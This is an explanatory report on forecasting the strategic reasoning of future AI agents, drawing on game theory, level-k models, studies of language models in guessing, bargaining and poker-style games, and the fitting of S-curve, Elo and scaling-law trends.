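# Forecasting the strategic competence of future AI agents from current scaling trends

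## Games, equilibrium and levels of reasoning

Strategic competence is the ability to choose well when the result also depends on what other reasoning parties choose, as in haggling over the price of a house. Economists have long used game theory to study it in people. Researchers now give the same games to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because companies have begun to use these models as agents that act on someone's behalf. Newer and larger models tend to play closer to the game-theoretic solution and to reason through more rounds of "what will the other side do?". The implications of these gains for agents a few model generations ahead depend first on what the games measure.

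### Games and their solutions

Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe a game as a formal model of an interactive situation. The model specifies the players, their possible strategies, what they know, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player likes an outcome. In one of their examples, an internet provider chooses between high and low quality service, while a customer decides whether to buy under a contract that lets her cancel if the service is poor. Each cell below gives the provider's payoff, then the customer's.

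| | Customer buys | Customer does not buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High quality | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Low quality | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other players' strategies. The provider's best response is high quality if the customer buys (2 instead of 1) and low quality if the customer stays away (1 instead of 0). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This game has two: high quality with a purchase, and low quality without one. Both sides prefer the first, but the second also meets the definition. Equilibrium accuracy, the share of a model's decisions that match the equilibrium of the game, is therefore easiest to interpret in games with only one equilibrium.

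The case for treating equilibrium play as good play is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because an equilibrium strategy there secures the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. A natural measure of a departure from equilibrium is its exploitability, which is how much an ideal opponent could gain from it. For example, if someone playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of a quarter of a point per round.

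When players move in turn and can see every earlier move, backward induction finds the solution. One works out what the player making the last decision would do, then takes that answer as fixed when working out the decision before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two suspects have promised each other silence, and the second decides after seeing what the first did. Each gets 3 if both stay silent and 2 if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor gets 4 and the other gets 0. The second suspect does better by confessing whatever the first did, since she gets 4 rather than 3 if he stayed silent, and 2 rather than 0 if he confessed. The first suspect foresees this and expects 0 from staying silent and 2 from confessing, so he confesses too, and each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would have had by keeping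 their promise.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

According to *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004), equilibrium requires both that players respond rationally to their beliefs and that their beliefs about the other players are correct. A perfectly rational player with wrong beliefs will miss the equilibrium, as a simple guessing game shows.

In what economists often call a beauty contest, everyone in a group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) gives a short proof. If some players named positive numbers in equilibrium, two thirds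 of the average would be below the highest of those numbers, so a player who named the highest could improve their chances by going lower.

When players each pick a number from 0 to 100 and try to guess two thirds of the average, few go straight to the equilibrium of 0. The level-k model describes how far they get. Reasoning depth, or level, is the number of rounds of "I respond to what they would do" that a player carries out. A level-0 player carries out none and is usually assumed to pick at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses two thirds of the level-1 guess. Continuing this pattern, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k.

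Camerer and his co-authors prefer a variant, the cognitive hierarchy, in which each player believes that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, where τ is the average number of steps. With τ at 1.5, about 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 13% take three. The two models give the same guesses at first and then part ways:

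| Level | Guess if all others are one level below | Guess if others are a mixture of lower levels (τ = 1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 15 | 24 |
| 4 | 10 | 23 |

The guesses in the middle column approach 0. Those in the right-hand column level off in the low twenties, because even a player who reasons many levels deep still allows for opponents who hardly reason at all. A guess of 24 is roughly level 2 on one model and level 3 on the other, so an estimate of someone's reasoning depth means little unless the report also names the model used.

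### How people play it

Nagel ran the two-thirds game with 67 people, in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of about $13 a round. Their first guesses averaged 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and at most one in ten was at level 3 or deeper. The best guess was about 24.5, two thirds of the average, so a player who reasoned all the way to equilibrium and chose 0 would have lost to people who stopped at level 2.

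The result has held up. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, had 72 students at the University of Virginia play the same game and got an average of 36.56. Each player first had to write to an anonymous teammate and argue for a guess, so the study also recorded the players' reasoning. Research assistants read the messages and classed eleven of the 72 players as clearly level 0. Only three players had identified 0 as the equilibrium.

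The estimated number of thinking steps varies with the players and the stakes. In the data that Camerer and colleagues collected, chief executives averaged 37.9, portfolio managers 24.3 and game theorists 19.1, which correspond to about 1.0, 2.8 and 3.7 steps. In a version of the game with its equilibrium at 72, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimated number of steps. Across nearly a hundred games of various kinds, averages between one and two steps fit the data, and Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a default for new games.

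People who stop early may still be able to reason further. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, think that people stop mainly because they expect others to stop early, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Varying the number of players can help separate this explanation from limited reasoning ability. With two players, the lower guess always wins, so 0 is a safe choice whatever the opponent does, and guessing higher is an error of analysis. With three or more players, a guess above 0 may reflect a sensible view of the others. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, use the two-player version to identify strong reasoners and a larger one to study what people believe about their opponents.

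Distance from equilibrium is a poor measure of how deeply players reason, at least once they have feedback. Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the results after each one. Median guesses fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. When Nagel counted steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth was still two, so players moved closer to equilibrium mostly because their starting point kept dropping.

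Estimates of depth also depend on what one assumes about level 0. In the 11–20 game, two players each pick a whole number in that range and receive that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for picking exactly one below the other. Level 0 takes 20, level 1 takes 19, and level 2 takes 18. In 2018, Jacob Goeree and colleagues put the numbers in a row of boxes, with 20 at the right end and 19 at the far left, and gave the bonus for choosing the box just left of the opponent's. Getting from 20 to 19 then took nine steps of undercutting, yet people still crowded onto those two numbers, as if many of them were reasoning nine levels deep. Wang and colleagues found the same crowding, but their players' messages suggest that some people chose 19 without reasoning strategically. Of the 31 players whom the researchers classed as level 0 in this game, twelve picked 20 and eight picked 19, and the standard count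 would put those eight at level 9.

### Dividing a surplus

Somebody always wins the fixed prize in the guessing game, but in a negotiation there may be nothing to win unless both sides agree. Suppose a dealer has offered a seller $60 for a bicycle, and a private buyer could get an equally good one elsewhere for $100. These alternatives are their outside options, meaning what each gets if they make no deal. The seller will therefore accept no less than $60, and the buyer will pay no more than $100. These limits are called reservation prices.

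The surplus is the gain that a deal creates over what both sides would have without it. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) write it as b − s, where b is the buyer's reservation price and s is the seller's. A side's surplus share is the fraction of the surplus it obtains. At a price p, the buyer's share is (b − p)/(b − s) and the seller's is (p − s)/(b − s). Here b is $100 and s is $60, so the surplus is $40, and a price of $70 gives the buyer 75% of it and the seller 25%.

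Skill only partly determines the outcome. If the dealer raises the offer to $80, the surplus shrinks to $20 and the buyer can no longer get the bicycle for $70, however well she negotiates. Surplus share also doesn't account for failed negotiations. Someone who takes 75% of the surplus but closes only half of the possible deals gets 37.5% of the available surplus, less than the 50% earned by someone who always closes at an even split. Bergemann and his co-authors therefore report a deal rate as well. In about 35% of their scenarios, no price suits both sides, so the right move is to walk away.

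The experiment is a tournament among five AI models. Each model plays buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings, for 15,000 negotiations in all. Five of the 25 pairings are self-play (games between copies of one model), and the other twenty are cross-play (games between different models). Self-play can show whether copies of a model reach agreement or deadlock, but not which model is the stronger bargainer. The buyer's and seller's shares add up to one, so a model playing itself averages 50% however well it bargains. Only cross-play can show how much a capability gap (the difference in measured ability between two parties to an interaction) affects their shares, and even then the result may not hold for opponents outside the tournament.

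### From a test score to a forecast

A forecast about future agents depends on a chain of four claims, each of which can be wrong even if the others are right. The first is about measured skill, meaning how today's models score in games like these. The second is about projected skill, meaning the scores that models a few generations ahead would reach. The third is about projected behaviour, meaning how those models would act in actual use. The fourth is about the results they would get against a particular opponent.

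A test of strategic reasoning can fail because the model already knows the game. Textbooks and decades of papers discuss the two-thirds game, and Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the solutions to such classics instead of computing them. A test can also fail because players at different levels make the same move. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the example of two parties who each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims six items out of ten, the best response is to claim the other four, and the best response to that is to claim six, so a level-2 player looks identical to a level-0 player. Zhang and Sarkar built games to avoid both problems. In these games, models reasoned accurately to a given depth when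 they were given a description of how deeply the opponent thinks, but did much worse when they had to work this out from 30 of its past moves. A high score on one of these strategic skills therefore does not guarantee a high score on the other.

Even if the measurements of past models are sound, the trend across them may speed up or flatten. Some scores must eventually flatten, because equilibrium accuracy cannot exceed 100% and guesses cannot go below 0.

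How a model's skill affects its behaviour depends on its disposition, meaning how it tends to play rather than how well it could play. An agent may solve the Prisoner's Dilemma by backward induction in a test and still keep its promise to stay silent in practice, because its developers trained it to cooperate or its user told it to. Greater skill would then change its behaviour little.

Finally, an agent's results depend on its opponents. In the guessing game, an agent that always names 0 would have lost to Nagel's players. One that names 25 would have done very well against them, but would lose to agents that all name 0.

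## Measured gains in equilibrium play and reasoning depth

The clearest jump in measured reasoning depth came when AI companies began training models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The evidence that larger model size alone increases reasoning depth is much weaker.

### Reasoning models and larger models

Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared three standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) with three reasoning models that had this training (OpenAI's o1, Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). Each model gave 100 answers per condition in three games that economists have long used with people, including the two-thirds game and the 11–20 game. Before playing, all six models answered questions about the rules correctly and chose a suitable number when told the other players'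 picks, so their shallow guesses did not come from misunderstanding the game.

In the two-thirds game with eleven players, the reasoning models reasoned at least one to two levels deeper on average than the standard ones, and o1 went deepest. Gemini 1.5 averaged just under one step, close to the human figure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also a standard model, reasoned more deeply than people. When groups of eleven copies of one model played ten rounds with feedback, the standard models also improved, but more slowly than the reasoning models. Some of that improvement may be superficial, because Nagel's human players also moved towards 0 over several rounds without reasoning any deeper.

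This comparison mixes reasoning training with everything else that changed between model generations. DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner one, because its reasoning model, R1, was built from the same base model as its standard model, V3. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan et al., NeurIPS 2025) tested both among 22 models. Each model played 13 small games 30 times. The paper measured depth as τ, the average number of thinking steps in the cognitive hierarchy, and allowed for random error in the choices. R1 scored higher than V3 in ten of the 13 games. The gap was widest in the three cooperation games, where V3 scored between 0.0 and 1.1 steps and R1 between 3.6 and 4.2.

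Model size had much less effect. The version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training) scored higher on reasoning depth than the version with 405 billion in eight of the 13 games. More reasoning compute, the computation a model uses to think before it acts (usually counted in tokens), did not reliably help either. Both o1 and R1 wrote their shortest reasoning in the types of game where they did best. Asking standard models to think step by step had mixed effects. In one competitive game, it raised Claude 3 Opus's score and lowered GPT-4o's.

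Some of these games cannot measure depth, however. In one competitive game o1 scored 4.7, but in a game of the Prisoner's Dilemma type it scored 0.1. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a level-1 player and a level-5 player both confess. A model that always stayed silent would score near 0 no matter how carefully it reasoned, because silence can only be modeled as random error in the fitted formula.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) isolated the effect of size by testing six models from one family, Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The tests covered 360 combinations of settings. In the two-thirds game, guesses fell steadily with size at three of the five levels of randomness, but only after Teo excluded the 3-billion and 32-billion models. The four remaining models would appear in that order by chance one time in 24.

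The two exceptions show that a single guess can be misleading. The 3-billion model guessed about 0.9, almost the equilibrium, when Teo compressed its parameters to four bits each. It guessed 44.5 with eight bits and 39.2 with sixteen, so the near-equilibrium guess was a side effect of compression. The 32-billion model guessed 44.44 every time. That is shallower than level 1 on the usual count from 50, but starting from 100 and taking two thirds twice also gives 44.44, so the model may have reasoned two steps from a different starting point.

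Teo also looked for backward induction in a ten-round game in which players contribute tokens to a shared pot, though each would earn more by keeping them. Even when the prompt announced the final round, the largest model kept contributing at every level of randomness but one. Teo notes that larger models in another benchmark stop contributing at the end, so backward induction may appear above 32 billion parameters.

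### How deep models choose to go

Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) gave frontier models versions of the two-thirds game. Teo reports that the models guessed around 18, where people guess 37. The models' guess lies between level 2 and level 3. It would beat the average person's guess but is too low for a group like Nagel's, where the best guess was about 24.5.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the models' assumptions about their opponents. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) varied the description of the opponents for eight models. Against opponents described as human, five of the eight most often played at level 2, which is close to the best reply to real human players. All eight played the equilibrium of 0 when the opponents were described as copies of themselves. In their written reasoning, some models predicted that other AI systems would play about one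 level above humans because those systems had learned from human text.

When the prompt asked models to explain their reasoning but didn't give the opponent's level, most stopped at level 3 or 4, though many could go much further when asked. A model's guess therefore depends on its predictions about the other players as well as its ability. If a future model guesses 22 where its predecessor guessed 10, it may have become better at predicting people.

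### A game that separates ten levels

To measure ability alone, a test has to fix the player's beliefs and make every level of reasoning visible in the player's choice. Zhang and Sarkar formalize the second requirement. If a(k) is the move of a level-k player, a game can reveal depth up to level K only if a(0), a(1), ..., a(K) are all different.

Many familiar games fail this test. The Prisoner's Dilemma fails at level 2, because levels 1 and 2 both confess. The two-thirds game passes in theory, but the guesses of its higher levels are all close to 0. Level 9 guesses 1.3 and level 10 guesses 0.9, so a little rounding hides the difference. In any game with a limited number of moves, higher levels must eventually repeat a move that a lower level chose, which limits the depth the game can test.

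Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed a new game, Ring 11–20. Five players sit in a circle, and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and earns that amount. A player gets a bonus of 10 for picking exactly three less than the neighbour on the left, and a bonus of 3 for picking exactly seven more than the neighbour on the right. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. A player at any higher level expects both neighbours to be one level lower. The table shows the best move at each level, excluding any pick above 20.

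| Level | Expected number of both neighbours | Three less | Seven more | 20 with no bonus | Best move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 17 + 10 = 27 | – | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 + 10 = 24 | – | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 + 10 = 21 | – | 20 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 18 + 3 = 21 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 + 10 = 25 | – | 20 | 15 |

The full sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, and it returns to 20 at level 10. A model that had only noticed the initial pattern would keep subtracting three and answer 8 at level 4, where the correct answer is 18. The other three games in the study are adapted from known ones, and their answers change by a constant amount at almost every level. A model could therefore reach a deep level in those games by extending the pattern, so the Ring results are the strongest evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

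Four models played against opponents from level 0 to level 9, so the correct answers ran from level 1 to level 10. Zhang and Sarkar dropped level 10 for the Ring because it looks like level 0. In one condition the prompt described the opponent's level, and in the other the model saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves.

| Game | Told the level: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Told the level: Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek v4 Pro | Inferring it from past moves: all four |
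| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modified 11–20 | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49% | 84–88% | under 3% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

When the prompt gave the level, three of the four models were right most of the time, even in the Ring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse because it usually stopped one level short when the level was above 4. In every game, at least 91% of its answers were within one level of the right one, and its written reasoning showed correct best responses but ended one step early. At about the level where this began, the researchers also switched from describing opponents in ordinary language to numbering them, as in "Level 5", so the shortfall may come from how the model read the prompt.

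For the deeper opponents, the prompt also explained that each level responds to the one below and described what level 0 does. So a high score shows that a model can carry out a long calculation once someone has set it up. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli similarly found that most of the models they tested could follow an opponent's stated level to considerable depth, and that the models' errors in the two-thirds game came largely from arithmetic with decimals.

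### Inferring the opponent from past play

The last column of the table appears to show that models can follow an opponent's reasoning but often cannot detect it. The opponents' recorded moves contain random errors, and the table gives the results for the least error-prone opponents. When the records contained more errors, accuracy fell further and the models' moves no longer matched their stated beliefs about the opponent.

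But much of the collapse in the auction and the demand game comes from the scoring. Zhang and Sarkar count only the best response to an opponent who plays their level without error as correct. The opponents in the records do make errors, so the most profitable reply to them is often a different move.

In this version of the Nash demand game, two players each claim part of a prize of 20. If the claims add up to more than 20, the lower claim earns 80% of its value and the higher one earns nothing. A level-3 opponent's most common claim is 17, so 16 is scored as the correct answer. But under the formula that generated the records, this opponent claims 17 only about 44% of the time and nearly always claims less otherwise. Against that mixture, a claim of 16 earns about 5.7 on average, while a claim of 13 earns about 9.4. A model that inferred the mixture from the record and chose the most profitable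 claim would therefore be marked wrong.

In the auction, the same calculation usually puts the best bid one above the scored answer, and 78–90% of the models' bids were within one level of that answer. In the modified 11–20 game, the opponents seldom err, so the scored answer is usually also the most profitable one. The models got 81–91% right there with no description of the opponent. Models can evidently learn a good deal from a clear record, but we can infer little from the scores near zero about how much they learn from a noisy one.

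The models differed widely in how often they wrote about what the opponent expected them to do. DeepSeek v4 Pro did so in 66% of these trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Claude was right in 40% of the trials where it did so and in 19% of the rest. The other three models showed a similar but smaller difference. This is only a correlation, and it rests on the same scoring, but it suggests that models do not always use the reasoning they are capable of.

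### Recall and computation

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used zero-sum games with randomly drawn payoffs to test how much of a model's skill is recall of famous games. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, had perfect accuracy on textbook games. On random games, it came close enough to equilibrium to count as a success in 34% of those with two moves per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even counting the best of four attempts. The simple rule of always picking the move whose worst outcome is least bad succeeded in 72%, 74% and 28%. Showing the model three solved examples cut its success on the smallest games from 34% to 10%.

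Nie and colleagues trained the model for about four hours on a single chip, using solved games with two or three moves per player. Its success rate on games with five moves per player rose from 2% to 61%, or 33% if only the first attempt counts. With twelve moves per player, it still failed almost every time. A developer who trained a model for this skill could therefore produce a sudden rise that no trend across ordinary models would predict.

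The low starting scores come from a small model that had to give probabilities in a fixed format without writing out any reasoning. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored even lower under these rules, but only 8% of its answers were in a readable format.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on well-known games with altered details. The models included three generations of Claude Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, which move beats which was reversed. The stronger models handled this well, while Mistral Large became erratic.

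Another version tripled the stakes whenever rock met paper, which moves the equilibrium from an even split to 60% scissors and 20% each for rock and paper. Many models still played close to an even split, which an opponent could exploit. The stronger models adapted better here too, so recall seems to explain more of the performance of weak models than of strong ones.

### Results from late 2026

The most recent evidence comes from games that no model could have memorised. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates two-player, poker-style betting games. In one game, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight, can risk a chip to peek at an opponent's card, and loses points at the end for every king. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games. The table gives the average strength of seven of the models in chips per game,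 where zero is the average of all twelve.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Strength | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | April–May | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April–May | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April–May | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April–May | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
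| Llama 3.3 70B | April–May | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

Newer and larger models generally did better; Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also computed exact equilibria for 27 games. Frontier models roughly broke even against equilibrium play in these games, while weaker models lost. Recall of solutions cannot explain this result, but the result does not prove that frontier models are unexploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy of picking at random, but would lose every round to an opponent who noticed the pattern.

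Gains among the top models are hard to see. GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, well within the margin of error, and Claude Fable 5.1 tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The September models met fewer opponents, so a real difference could have gone undetected. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as large on the eight hardest games as on all fifty, or 1.35 times after adjusting for the size of the stakes. Even on those eight games, the top six models were too close to rank.

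These results make reasoning depth a poor measure to extrapolate. Several models can already follow about ten levels when a prompt sets out the task, but without such a prompt their depth varies with the assumed opponent. Future scores could stop rising because models have reached the test's maximum depth, or fall because newer models predict shallower reasoning from people.

Models have more room to improve at predicting what a particular opponent will do. Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against fixed programs and found that telling them the program's strategy gained them about 0.7 chips per game, more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main tournament, each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so they had little chance to learn an opponent's habits. Forecasting this skill would require knowing how much of such a gain each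 new generation of models can achieve by watching an opponent play.

Researchers have begun to build tests of this kind. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models play a game repeatedly against an opponent who may be one of two types, each with its own payoffs. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) has models play 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed, against a program that reasons to a fixed depth. People play against the same program, and their winnings are a benchmark for how well a model anticipates its opponent.

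## Fitting and projecting a trend in strategic skill

To forecast from the scores of past models, a forecaster has to choose an input that the trend depends on, an outcome to predict, a curve that connects the two, and a range of error around the result. The scores alone often can't show which choices are right, and reasonable choices can lead to very different forecasts.

### Inputs and outcomes

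The input can be a model's number of parameters, its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), its reasoning compute, its score on a broad measure of general ability, or its release date. Comparing sizes within one family, as Teo did with Qwen 2.5, keeps most other things equal, but it isn't possible when companies keep model sizes secret. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used release dates for their main forecast because companies no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models. They suggest that the date reflects both better algorithms and larger training runs. Time itself doesn't improve a model, so a trend against release date lasts only while developers keep making these improvements at the same pace.

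A general ability score combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark can't distinguish between models that get nearly everything right, or between models that get almost everything wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts benchmarks of very different difficulty on one scale, which gives a much longer record of progress than any single benchmark.

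The outcome measure has to rise or fall reliably with skill. A model's guess in the two-thirds game doesn't, because a better model may guess lower or higher. Equilibrium accuracy works better, provided that each game has one equilibrium and the opponents play it. Winnings also work, but only against a fixed set of opponents. Shadarevian and colleagues set zero at the average of their twelve models, so adding a few stronger models would lower the scores of the original twelve.

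The testing setup also has to stay the same. Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. It solved about 33% of them, while the best public setup using the same model solved 62.2%. Their forecasts for January 2026 were 54% for simple setups and 87% for the best ones. Strategic tests have the same problem, since one negotiating agent may have a calculator and notes from past deals while another has only a short prompt.

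### Curves and ceilings

Suppose that three generations of a model, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, choose the equilibrium move in 50%, 73% and 88% of test games. A straight line through these scores gives 108% for the next generation, which is impossible. Forecasters therefore usually fit an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling:

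score = c / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here t counts generations after the first model, c is the ceiling, a sets the starting point and b sets the steepness. The curve matches all three scores when c = 100, a = 0 and b = 1, and misses each by less than three points when c = 92, a = 0.1 and b = 1.4.

| | First model | Second | Third | One generation ahead | Two generations ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
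| Measured score | 50 | 73 | 88 | | |
| Straight line | 51 | 70 | 89 | 108 | 127 |
| S-curve, ceiling of 100 | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 | 98 |
| S-curve, ceiling of 92 | 48 | 75 | 87 | 91 | 92 |

Two generations ahead, one S-curve gives an error rate of about 2% and the other about 8%. An opponent exploiting mistakes would find about four times as many in the second case.

More testing could help tell the curves apart, but it would take many games. If each model plays 100 test games, a score of 73% has a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 1,900 games per model.

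Measuring the ceiling directly may be easier. In a game with a known solution, a researcher can give the same test to a program that plays the solution. If the program scores only 92%, the missing eight points are due to a fault in the test. Zhang and Sarkar's Nash demand game would probably fail this check when the opponent's record contains errors, because their scoring can mark the most profitable claim as wrong.

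Raw percentages are also a poor guide to the pace of progress. On the curve with a ceiling of 100, the gains shrink from 23 points to 15, then 7, then 3, even though a + bt, the quantity inside the formula, rises by one each time. Someone who looked only at the percentages would think progress was slowing.

Pimpale and colleagues estimated the range of error by bootstrapping. They drew 10,000 random resamples of their data, refitted the curve to each one and looked at how widely the forecasts spread. This accounts for having data on only a few models, but it can't reveal an error in the curve's assumed ceiling, because every refit uses the same one. They set the ceiling at 100% for most benchmarks. For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks whose scores can exceed 1, they used 1.67, the average of the test designers' estimates of the best achievable result on each task.

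*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, addresses the choice of curve more directly. It fits several candidates to past data, from a straight line to a hyperbola (a curve that keeps speeding up), and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fit. The example above has only three scores, which is too few to leave any out.

### Elo ratings

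Percentage scores can rise only slightly once they are near their maximum, but ratings from head-to-head play can keep rising as long as players keep finding better ways to win.

An Elo rating is a score computed from head-to-head results, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who wins how often. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score is

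1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The expected score depends only on the gap between two players' ratings. An agent rated 1,200 should score 76% against one rated 1,000. If both gain 300 points, the gap is still 200 and the expected score is still 76%. A forecast that agents will be 300 points stronger in two years is therefore not enough to predict whether a user's agent will win more often. That requires a forecast of the gap, for example between a paid model and a free one, or between a new agent and a person whose skill hasn't changed. In bargaining, equal gains might still change how often the two sides reach a deal, but a rating based on wins and losses doesn't measure this.

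The formula also assumes that a single number can describe each player. This assumption fails for three rock-paper-scissors players if one always picks rock, one always picks paper and one always picks scissors. Each always beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts an even contest for every pair.

### Scaling laws for game-playing programs

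Some of the most regular trends in playing strength come from programs that learned a single board game. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained agents with AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. They rated 1,326 agents on Connect Four and 714 on Pentago, in which players try to get five in a row and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board.

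Elo ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, as long as the agents had trained for long enough. They also rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute when the agents were the best size for their compute budget. In both cases, multiplying the resource by ten always added the same number of points. If X is the resource and the gain per tenfold increase is 400α points, then player i's rating is 400α × log10(Xi/Xj) points above player j's. Putting this into the Elo formula gives player i's expected score:

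1 / (1 + (Xj/Xi)^α)

The expected score depends only on the ratio between the two players' resources, so it doesn't change if both developers increase their compute tenfold. For parameters, α was 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, so an agent twice the size of its opponent should score about 65%. For training compute, α was 0.55 in both games. An agent with twice its opponent's compute should score 59%, and one with ten times as much should gain 220 Elo points and score 78%.

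The trend ended only when agents came close to perfect play. Neumann and Gros could confirm this in Connect Four by comparing the agents with a solver, a program that can find the best move in any position. The largest agents were within ten Elo points of it. A forecaster could not have predicted this ceiling from the agents' earlier ratings. Once both players are that good, extra compute gives almost no advantage, whatever the formula predicts. Nobody has a comparable solver for haggling with a stranger, so a forecaster couldn't use the same method to tell when that trend was about to end.

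The exponent also differs between games. Neumann and Gros calculated from Andy Jones's 2021 results that α for compute was about 1.3 on small boards of Hex, another two-player game. With that value, ten times the compute would add 520 points rather than 220, for an expected score of 95%. Neumann and Gros were not certain why the exponents differed. The trend also depends on training time. Agents that trained for less time still improved in a straight line with size, but the line was flatter.

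Language models are even further from these conditions. AlphaZero trains only on one game, whereas a language model learns mostly from text and may get better at bargaining only as a side effect. Neumann and Gros's work is good evidence that playing strength can follow a smooth trend over a wide range, but it doesn't provide a slope for forecasting language models.

### Thinking for longer

Users can also give an agent more reasoning compute after training. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) measured the returns with a method they call Elo-per-token. They compared the best solution an agent found at each token budget with the best solutions at other budgets, then converted the results into Elo ratings.

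The baseline for judging the agents was to attempt the problem from scratch many times and keep the best result. Suppose one run gets n attempts and another gets m. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first run wins with probability n/(n + m). This equals 1/(1 + m/n), which is the Elo formula with a gap of 400 × log10(n/m). Ten times as many attempts therefore add exactly 400 points, whatever the problem, as long as ties don't occur.

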